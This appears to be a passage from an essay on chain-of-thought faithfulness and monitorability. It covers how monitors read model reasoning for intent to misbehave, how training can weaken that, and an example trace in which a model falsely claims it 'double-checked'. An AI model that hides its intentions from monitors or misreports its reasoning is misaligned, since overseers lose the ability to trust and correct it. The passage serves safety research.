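The first condition makes their definition stricter than the usual one. If a model guessed and wrote "I am guessing", the chain would be accurate but wouldn't count as faithful, because guessing isn't sound reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava's objection that an incomplete account isn't necessarily unfaithful applies to the third condition. Barez and colleagues partly allow for this, since they accept that a chain can be informative without matching every internal step. They also acknowledge the view that on difficult tasks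 the chain may be part of the computation, in which case faithfulness would have to be assessed task by task.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue for monitoring models by reading their chains of thought, which the subtitle calls "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. According to the summary in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), people can check current models' reasoning for an intent to misbehave because it is in ordinary language. This works best on tasks hard enough to force a model to write its reasoning down. The opportunity is fragile because developers could lose it by changing the rewards in reinforcement learning or by adopting latent reasoning.

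These positions are compatible, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. An explanation has to include the factors that mattered, whereas a monitor can be useful even if it detects only some misbehaviour. If a chain of thought contains a plan to delete someone's files, that is a good reason to stop the model, even if the chain leaves out much else. But a chain with no such plan is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

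In the cinema trace, for example, the false impression in line 3 wouldn't hide any misconduct from a monitor. But a reader who trusts the answer more because the model "double-checked" it would make the mistake that worries Barez and colleagues.

Monitoring therefore depends on whether the sentences that would reveal misbehaviour play the role in the model's computation that their conventional meaning suggests. Learning from human text makes this match likely, but later training can weaken it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

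*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes tracking such changes through legibility (whether people can follow the text) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). Both describe the text as a person reads it, so the cinema trace would score well on both. Researchers need causal tests like those Barez and colleagues recommend, such as altering the step or patching the activations behind it, to find out that line 3 is only a copy.
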